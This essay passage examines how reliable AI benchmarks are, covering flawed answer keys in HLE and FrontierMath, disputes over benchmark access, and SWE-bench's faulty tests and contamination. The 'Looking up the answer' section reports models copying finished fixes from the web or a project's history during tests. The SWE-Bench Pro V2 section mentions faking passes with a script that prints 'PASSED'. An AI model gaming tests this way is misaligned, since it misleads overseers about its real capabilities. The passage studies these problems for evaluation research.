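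HLE's instructions did not require reviewers to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than about five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for biology, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It ran a literature-searching AI agent on each question and its official answer, and had human experts check a sample of the agent's verdicts. The audit found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an element of which physicists have made only a few atoms, each lasting a fraction of a second.

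The makers responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They also announced a version of the exam that they would keep revising. The two figures are closer than they look, because an agent searching papers may count a disputed finding as a contradiction, while an expert may accept an answer that is defensible but not the only one. Depending on the figure used, a chemist or biologist who answered honestly could score only about 70–82% in these subjects.

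*HLE-Verified* (2026) extended the checking to the whole exam. Its reviewers accepted 641 questions unchanged and 1,170 after corrections, and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Models scored 7–10 points higher on average on the revised exam, so much of the apparent gap in their knowledge came from errors in the answer key. But the uncertain questions make up more than a quarter of the exam, so nobody can say what a perfect score would be.

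FrontierMath had many errors too, even though its makers paid mathematicians to write and vet each problem. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a second version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. If the official answers to all 147 had been wrong, a solver that gave only correct answers could have scored at most 58% on the first version. Some of the errors may not have affected the answer, so the true maximum was probably higher.

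These errors survived for a year and a half because no model scored well enough to expose them. Inspecting the questions that models miss, as Vendrow and colleagues did, saves little work when the best model misses 90% of an exam. By 2026 models could solve enough of the problems that their disagreements with the answer key helped reveal errors. Epoch then reran some older models on the corrected problems. Its posts, collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, report higher scores and a broadly similar ranking. A FrontierMath score from 2025 is comparable with a current one only if Epoch has rerun that model.

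### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems were kept private, which was supposed to prevent leaks but led to a dispute about who had access to them. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the benchmark (Fortune, 2025). The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which Epoch had not publicly mentioned before.

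In January 2025 a contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known who was funding the benchmark. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to e-mail problems, so they had assumed that no AI company would see their work. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in reply. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and said that the company had agreed verbally not to train on them.

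According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions of all except a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, asked for it before the launch in November 2024, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch told only some of them.

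Critics also noted that Besiroglu's first reply described the held-back problems as if they already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that week that his team was still developing them. His team had not verified the 25% score either, though he thought it was genuine. The critics added that a promise not to train on the problems would not stop OpenAI from using them to choose among trial models, an option its competitors did not have.

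When Epoch tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This does not prove misuse, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had shown in December, and OpenAI may have allowed the December model more computing time. The 50 held-back problems would not have settled the matter either. For a model that scores about 25%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between its scores on those 50 problems and the other 250 is around 13 points either way, so a moderate advantage from access would not show.

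Epoch has since said that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems and their solutions, and that only Epoch has the other 20.

### Why the next exam has no answer key

By 2026, leading models could solve most problems that specialists had spent days devising, and the specialists' answer keys were wrong too often to measure performance on the rest. Unsolved problems avoid both limits. No solution exists to leak into training data, and the examiner does not need to know the answer as long as someone can check a proposed one.

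In early 2026 Epoch AI released a pilot of 14 such problems. The launch announcement for this Open Problems set, *FrontierMath*, explains that each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M₂₃. A computer can quickly test whether a given polynomial has this property, but no known search could find one. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number, and the verifier tests the submitted method on large unsolved cases.

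The mathematicians who contributed the problems graded each as moderately interesting, a solid result, a major advance or a breakthrough. They also estimated how many people had seriously tried each one, with estimates ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. Epoch first gave the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models could generally solve easier variants with known answers. On the real problems, they ran unsuitable searches, or identified the problem as open and stopped.

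Within months, AI systems were solving them. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports a solution to a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove in several attempts. On 24 February, Epoch added a problem about a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square array of plus and minus ones with special properties. It provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI on 12 August, after a report from a team of three people and Claude. The same week, a group working closely with AI solved the M₂₃ problem, which its contributor had graded a major advance.

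A more famous list, the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, has also shrunk. Mathematicians solved one of them in the next 25 years. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a second, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By late November, Kelly and colleagues could also cite a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes a third problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

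### Trouble with open problems as a test

An open problem works as a test only once, because Epoch publishes each solution and a later model could look it up. Models released six months apart therefore face different lists. Epoch warned at launch that the set would not give a score for comparing models, but was meant to support statements such as "AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but no major advance".

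Nobody knows beforehand how hard the problems are, either. Contributors guessed that the best-placed mathematician would need anything from a week to ten years of full-time work for an even chance of success, and they stressed that these guesses might be no better than noise. Some problems may have no solution that the verifier can accept. Epoch aimed for at least an 80% chance that each could be solved as stated. At exactly 80%, about ten of 50 problems would be impossible, so even a perfect mathematician would solve only about 40, and nobody could find this noise ceiling by checking an answer key.

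The change log on the current page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows how much upkeep this takes. Epoch used four problems as examples at launch, including M₂₃. It withdrew two of the others in July 2026 because their verifiers would not reliably recognise correct solutions. In September it withdrew another problem because it no longer expected a counterexample small enough to check. It also withdrew the Brian and Larson problem, the first that AI had solved, after deciding in hindsight that it was not notable enough. That decision may be right, but a critic could fairly ask whether Epoch would have decided the same if the problem had stayed unsolved. Epoch had tried to guard against this by having contributors grade the problems in advance.

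Epoch also changed its rules for crediting a solution. At first a problem counted as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from AI. The M₂₃ authors said that nobody could sharply separate their ideas from the AI's, so Epoch recorded the solution as human. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for work in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and advised anyone who needs only two categories to count such work as AI solutions. A chart of AI successes can therefore rise because solutions were relabelled.

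Finally, AI companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely say how many they tried, so readers usually can't calculate a success rate. *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives this as a main reason for keeping a fixed list of problems, which Epoch AI expanded to 50 in July.

### Turning unsolved problems into a rate

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved problems for their importance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours.

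OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. This is weak evidence about which model is ahead, because if two equally good models solved two problems between them, one of them would have solved both about half the time. The result is compatible with Astra solving anywhere from about 0.4% to 10% of problems of this kind in general.

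The rate also depends on the budget. Astra solved three more problems when Epoch made further attempts with more money per attempt and varied harnesses. The successful attempts on those three cost between $363 and $1,384, all above the $300 limit. They would bring the score to five of 68, or 7%, but reaching that took over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch keeps the 3% as the score because the additional attempts followed no fixed protocol. Astra solved some problems consistently, including one in all six attempts and another in all four.

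The need for a Lean proof also lowers the rate, because a model that finds the right idea can still run out of money while formalising it. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove from first principles a deep result that the written proof could cite.

This list will also become less useful as solutions are published and then enter training data. Epoch plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. That keeps the comparison fair, but the common set shrinks as problems are solved, easiest first, which leaves fewer problems on which the models can differ.

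### The mathematicians' objection

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected to the push to solve mathematical problems "as a benchmark". Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls this push harmful to the subject and its community. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had already called for action on the use of AI in research.

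The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that famous problems served as landmarks because people could rarely solve one without new ideas, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually taught to students. Solving problems was thus a proxy for understanding. If companies pursue the proxy directly, they can produce true statements faster than anyone can absorb them. This resembles Goodhart's law, except that it harms mathematics as well as the measurement. The declaration also criticises rushed announcements that leave no time for a proper write-up or for crediting earlier work.

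In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but disputes the ranking of understanding above solutions. He writes that some mathematicians want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others want solutions because they lead to understanding. He thinks mathematicians fall all along this range, and he does not want to tell many of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free early access to models but has never paid him.

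Two other replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the standards for proof and understanding have changed many times, and that people can study machine proofs afterwards. He thinks that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, finds the complaint about companies naive because nobody should have expected them to share mathematicians' aims. He points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of results they publish, and thinks the medallists missed a chance to change that.

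Nguyen's point supports using famous problems to learn what AI can do, and the medallists do not deny that the solutions help show this. Their objection is strongest against treating a solution as a sign of deep new ideas. Epoch, which makes a similar distinction, considered as of July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques. It said that only analysis of the finished solutions would show whether a model had invented new theory. Mathematicians have to do that analysis by reading the proofs, which takes them longer than it takes the models to write them.

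## SWE-bench: three versions and two withdrawals

A program is easier to check than a proof because a computer can run it to test whether it works. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this to build SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs that programmers had already made.

The repairs come from GitHub, a website where people develop software together. A user who finds a bug opens an "issue" that describes it. A programmer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, which often includes new automatic tests of the repaired behaviour. In SWE-bench, a model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code).

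The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they check whether the patch fixes the bug. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the repair, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. The model gets the point only if every test passes.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks, whose human-written fixes changed 33 lines on average. The best model tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. The researchers pointed out that they could keep adding tasks with little human effort and test each model on issues newer than its training data. In practice, model developers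 came to report scores on a fixed subset.

The programmers who wrote the tests could see the particular repair they were checking, so their tests may reject a model's repair that is different but also correct.

### From 2,294 tasks to 500

As part of its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how well its models could work on their own. It suspected that faulty tasks made the models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear its description was and how unfair its tests were. OpenAI dropped any task that even one reviewer rated 2 or 3 for either fault.

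Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Altogether, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. It kept 500 of these, including as many as possible that would take a programmer more than an hour.

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, with the best available harness in each case. Some of the increase came from the new set's larger share of easy tasks. But average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which means many of the discarded tasks were probably impossible rather than just hard. OpenAI warned at the time that training data from the internet probably included the tasks.

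### The first withdrawal

Progress on Verified had slowed by early 2026, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

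They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for things that weren't requested in the description. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too narrow. Pylint checks Python code and includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The issue is a request for these diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who wrote the original fix put part of it in a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests start by importing that function, but its name doesn't appear in the issue. A model that makes the diagrams show type hints correctly but gives the function another name will fail, because the test file stops with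 an error before checking any diagrams.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model often failed. If the other 362 are sound, 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, or 16.4%, which is still more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If all 82 were impossible to solve honestly, the noise ceiling would be 83.6%. But a table in R&D World (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a score of 95.5% in June, so that model must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. It may have inferred some of the hidden requirements from a project's conventions, and it may also have memorized the fixes.

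### Signs of memory

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, which comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail from Django's public history, that the software had a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and the model implemented it.

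A model that worked only from the description would probably have failed this task. An unstated requirement gives an advantage to models that have seen the answer, so faulty tests and contamination make each other worse.

OpenAI then looked for contamination in models from three companies. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the human-written fix and the tests, and allowed it up to 15 turns to get the same details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. A separate model rated how much each of the three revealed, and another check on the strongest cases ensured that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much itself. All three models could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

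OpenAI published examples from this probe but no rate, so the probe cannot show how much the exposure raised scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to an estimate by disguising the tasks. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near each bug without changing what it did. A class called `QuerySet`, for instance, could become `LedgerSuite`. Four models scored 6.0 to 14.4 points lower on the disguised version of Verified. The same disguise did not lower their success rates on tasks created after the models' release, so it had not simply made the tasks harder, and familiarity probably explains most of the drop. Three of the four were small or fast models, so the drop could be different for the largest ones.

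OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Until better tests were available, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro's fast rise

Scale AI published SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. The human solutions average 107 lines of changes across four files. The company published 731 of the tasks, held back 858 similar ones and took the other 276 from private code it had bought from start-ups.

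Scale tried to avoid both of Verified's problems. To prevent contamination, it chose public projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Scale expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. To prevent unfair failures, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where it mattered, the function names that the tests use.

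In February, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination on Pro than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI recommended Pro before auditing its tests.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise came from looser test conditions. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at launch, but Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the official leaderboard, now lists it at 41.8%. Scale ran some models with a cost limit and at most 50 steps and others with no cost limit and up to 250 steps. If the looser conditions explain all of GPT-5's 18.5-point gain, they could account for about a third of the 57-point rise.

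Changing the harness could also reverse a ranking. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares CAIS's own results with the developers' figures. OpenAI had reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic had reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. When CAIS ran both models in the same simple harness, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%.

### The second withdrawal

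In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents that could search the project's code and run its tests examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The count was 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced engineers looked at each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automatic analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

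The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, a difference of nearly 40 tasks. The agents may also have been less likely to count vague descriptions as faults, because they could often work out what was meant from nearby code. Both counts could be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

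Some faults in tasks lower scores and others raise them, so an estimate that 30% of tasks are broken does not put the noise ceiling at 70%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions ask for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Tests that check too little let wrong solutions pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that 28.5% of a sample of 49 Verified tasks had tests that accepted an incorrect patch. Across 134 sets of results, models scored 14 points higher on these tasks than on others that people had rated about as difficult.

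OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and named no replacement. It asked for new benchmarks written from the start by experienced developers, because tests taken from old pull requests were not designed to check other people's solutions.

### Looking up the answer

A model can also find the answer while it is taking the test. In June 2026, Jain investigated this for Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public tasks and judged that 63% of its successes used a retrieved answer. In 57% of the attempts, the model found the finished repair on the public web. In 9%, it searched the project's saved history, which still included the later change that fixed the bug.

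Jain then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

These figures also suggest that Opus 4.8 often looked up answers it did not need. Retrieved answers contributed about 55 points to its first score, but blocking retrieval lowered that score by only 14. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieval, though it may have memorized some of the repairs. Scale saw a similar pattern with another frontier model, which copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks and still solved 237 of them when GitHub was blocked.

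To prevent this kind of cheating, the evaluator has to seal the environment the model works in, even if the training data is clean. Evaluators do this differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.8 was 69.2%, lower than even Jain's sealed result.

### Scale AI's repairs

Scale responded with a new version in October 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that AI audits had flagged. When a task's instructions and tests disagreed, they could change only the instructions, and they dropped most tasks whose tests were at fault. A reworded task went into the new version only after a colleague who had not seen the original solved it from the new text.

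The team also changed the benchmark so that an agent can connect only to its own model and its patch is graded on a fresh copy of the project. Previously, the researchers could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the computer's Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

The total of 480 repaired or dropped tasks is far higher than OpenAI's counts because Scale included small technical problems. For 228 tasks, the main repair was to the grading software or the environment it ran in, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when it needed only a few. Excluding these leaves 252 tasks, close to the 249 counted by engineers in OpenAI's audit. This somewhat supports OpenAI's estimate, although the two groups may contain different tasks.

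Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of V2, all but four tasks, so the benchmark was saturated at the top on the day it appeared. Scores on a set of 51 especially hard tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but do not separate the best four models. Dan and colleagues argue, much as Nadgir and colleagues did for CORE-Bench, that the benchmark is still useful for comparing cheaper models, measuring costs and noticing when a new release makes a product worse.

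The new version can't extend the old series of scores, however. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions that the researchers examined, every model setup they had tried on the old version had failed the same 18. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Much of the rise from 80.3% to 99.4% could therefore come from the repairs rather than real progress, and only linking the two versions could show how much.

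The repairs also do not rule out memorization, because the tasks are older than the models. A comparison with scores on Scale's 858 held-out tasks could help, but Scale has said it will not publish results for that set on its public leaderboards.

### Who gains when a test is retired

When the leading models all score about 80%, another point will not impress customers, but a developer whose model is well ahead on a new test can announce that lead. Developers also have reason to complain if a faulty test understates what their models can do.

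The timing of OpenAI's decisions looks suspicious. In December 2025 its GPT-5.2-Codex had the best score on SWE-Bench Pro, 56.4%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025). In February OpenAI recommended the test to everyone. By June its GPT-5.5 was at 58.6%, far behind Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3%. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

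But OpenAI had good reasons in both cases, whatever its motives. It had helped create Verified, so its first audit found fault with its own work. Chen and colleagues later independently found strong signs of contamination. Artificial Analysis had removed Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, weeks before OpenAI's announcement, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Scale's repairs then confirmed that many of Pro's tasks had been faulty.

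OpenAI also had a public reason to care, because it uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. A test that understates a model's abilities could lead OpenAI to use too few safeguards.

OpenAI did benefit from Pro's removal. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another test, DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Some of this gain may have corrected an unfair disadvantage, because Jain found that blocking retrieval generally lowered the scores of GPT models less than those of the newest Claude models.

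The harder problem is how developers choose which tests to audit. If each developer looks for faults only in tests on which it is losing, every fault it reports may be real, but equally serious faults will remain in the tests on which it is winning. Audits by outsiders on a fixed schedule would avoid this bias, as would the rules set in advance that Akhtar and colleagues propose.

Companies that make replacements have interests too. DeepSWE comes from the company Datacurve. The tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) come from engineers in a network run by Toptal, which supplies freelance workers, so the benchmark also advertises their skill. In the Cursor post, Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench, but also reports that Cursor's model had the largest drop of any on Pro, which the company could have left out. Academic researchers also get attention for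 new tests, and the SWE-bench news page shows that the benchmark's makers had moved on to a new one, ProgramBench, by May 2026.

OpenAI's February post also praised GDPval, one of the company's own tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took its tasks from the work of people in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. Professionals wrote the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, against 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI was therefore promoting a test that it controlled and led while retiring one that anyone could run.

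That criticism has some force, but GDPval is not mainly a coding test, and OpenAI recommended Scale's benchmark to replace Verified. Private tasks and human graders also address the two faults the audit found, but outsiders have to trust the company about tasks they can't see.

Publishing the February audit reduced the need for such trust. Anyone can open pylint-4551 and see that its tests require a function name that the issue never mentions. If OpenAI had just left Verified out of its next announcement, readers could not have told whether it did so because the benchmark was flawed or because its model had scored badly.

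### What developers report now

Developers have not agreed on a successor. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, has no scores for GDPval or any version of SWE-bench. Its coding results come from Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, an Artificial Analysis index and a set of OpenAI's own database tasks. Anthropic was still publishing scores on both Verified and Pro in June. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a new model from August, also uses Pro, but with the projects' histories altered so that agents can't find the answers there.

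The same models compare very differently on the new tests. On DeepSWE, in OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 73.7%, so the leaders are already nearly tied. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scores 57.9%, Opus 5 52.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 19.1%. Depending on which test a reader saw, Google's model would seem either to have caught up with the other two in programming or to be far behind them.

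## Tests with new questions and rankings by vote

SWE-bench's tasks were public before most of the models it tested existed. Some benchmark makers avoid this problem by continually collecting new questions. Chatbot Arena does this too, but it has no answer key. Instead, members of the public choose which of two answers they prefer. Because both designs have a constant supply of new questions, the tests should in principle stay useful for as long as someone maintains them.

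### Questions written to fool a model

*Dynabench* (2021) introduced a website where people write test questions to fool a current model. A person types a question, the model answers at once, and the person keeps trying until it makes a mistake. For example, a model that judges film reviews might read "I would have loved this film if I had slept through it" as favourable. Other people check that the question is fair, and the questions that fooled the model become a new test set. The next round uses a stronger model. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) let outsiders set up their own tasks on the site with a short configuration file.

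A test built from questions that fool current models gets harder as models improve, but its scores are difficult to interpret. Suppose two models each answer 80% of ordinary questions correctly and make unrelated mistakes. On questions chosen because the first model got them wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second about 80%, although they are equally good. Scores from different rounds aren't comparable either, because each round's difficulty depends on which model people were trying to fool. Questions with wrong answer keys also accumulate, as they did in Humanity's Last Exam, unless people check the answers carefully.

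### Dated questions as a test for memory

LiveCodeBench takes its questions from programming contests, which publish new problems every week. To build it, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and labelled each with its contest date. Evaluators can then score a model using only problems published after its cutoff, the date its training data ends, so it can't have memorised them.

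They can also compare its scores on problems from before and after the cutoff. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, released in autumn 2023, solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. There were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so a single month's score could easily be off by 20 points, but chance can't explain a fall of about 60. Codestral, a model from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. That evidence is weaker because the drop is just under two standard errors, assuming the problems were spread evenly over the year.

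A lower score on new problems could just mean that the new problems are harder. Jain and colleagues checked this in two ways. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, before any of the contests, so all the problems were new to it, and its scores changed little from month to month. DeepSeek's models did about equally well on old and new AtCoder problems. If contest problems in general had become harder, those scores should have fallen too. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's training data included LeetCode problems and their solutions.

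The method detects whether a model has memorized particular problems, but new contest problems often reuse old ideas, and Spiesberger and colleagues showed that training on similar questions can also raise scores. The method also needs a steady supply of new problems. A model whose training data ends in mid-2026 could have seen every contest problem from 2025, so an evaluator who wants to test it fairly has to discard those and find newer ones.

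### LiveBench's rolling replacement

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a wider range of skills, with 18 tasks in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. In one task, the model corrects spelling mistakes that a program has inserted into the summary of a recent scientific paper. In another, it puts the shuffled sentences of a new film's plot back in order. Every question has a definite answer that a program can check.

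White and colleagues planned to replace a sixth of the questions every month, so the whole test would be new after about six months. They replace the oldest and easiest tasks first and keep each batch of new questions private for a month. In practice, updates came less often. By late November 2024, five months after the launch, the team had completed two updates. The first added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000.

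The makers were still updating LiveBench in November 2026, although it had become a different test. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LiveBench 2.0 has seven parts, and that in five of them the model works as an agent, for example by browsing the web or doing research. Gemini 4 Neon leads with 87.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 share second place with 84.9%. The three differ more in price, with each successful task costing about $1.94 with Astra, $2.65 with Neon and $9.85 with Fable.

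LiveCodeBench has fared worse, and Artificial Analysis now lists it under "Legacy Evaluations", next to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The top three scores in the site's *All evaluations* are 91.7% (Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025), 90.8% and 89.6%. LLM Stats, a website that collects published results, puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max first with 93.5%, but only one of the 74 scores on its list comes from an independent evaluator.

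### Why new questions don't prevent saturation

A new question prevents a model from remembering the answer, but it isn't necessarily harder. Most of LiveCodeBench's AtCoder problems come from contests for beginners, which are about as difficult this year as last year. A model that can solve 95% of these problems will solve about 95% of next month's. Jain and colleagues also left out the hardest problems because the models of early 2024 solved almost none of them, and the scores would have been too close to zero to compare. That was sensible at the time, but it limited the benchmark's difficulty to a level that later models reached.

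Developers can also still practise for the type of question. For LiveBench's spelling task, they can insert mistakes into any number of old summaries.

A benchmark's makers can raise the difficulty as models improve. White and colleagues aimed for questions that the best models would answer correctly 30–70% of the time. The top score was within that range at the end of 2024, at 64.7%, but is now above it, at 87.4%.

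Raising a test's difficulty makes it harder to measure progress. Suppose a test has six equal parts and a model averages 60%. The makers remove the easiest part, on which the model scored 90%, and add one on which it scores 40%. The model's average falls by (90 − 40)/6, or about 8 points, though the model hasn't changed. A new model that scores 60% on the revised test is better than the old one, but a chart of top scores would show no progress.

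The effect was small in LiveBench's first two updates. Among models tested throughout, average scores fell by about 1.2%, and the order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997. But a high correlation was easy to get because most of the questions had stayed the same and the models ranged from very small ones to the best available. Later changes were larger. Aigazine reported a complete overhaul around New Year 2026, after which Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.2%. Akhtar and colleagues had recorded a top score of about 79% for their study. Epoch AI notes that each release has a fixed set of tasks, so scores are comparable within a release. The scores of 64.7%, 79%, 76.2% and 87.4% come from different tests and can't be read as one trend unless the releases are linked on a common scale.

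### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected more than 240,000 votes by early 2024.

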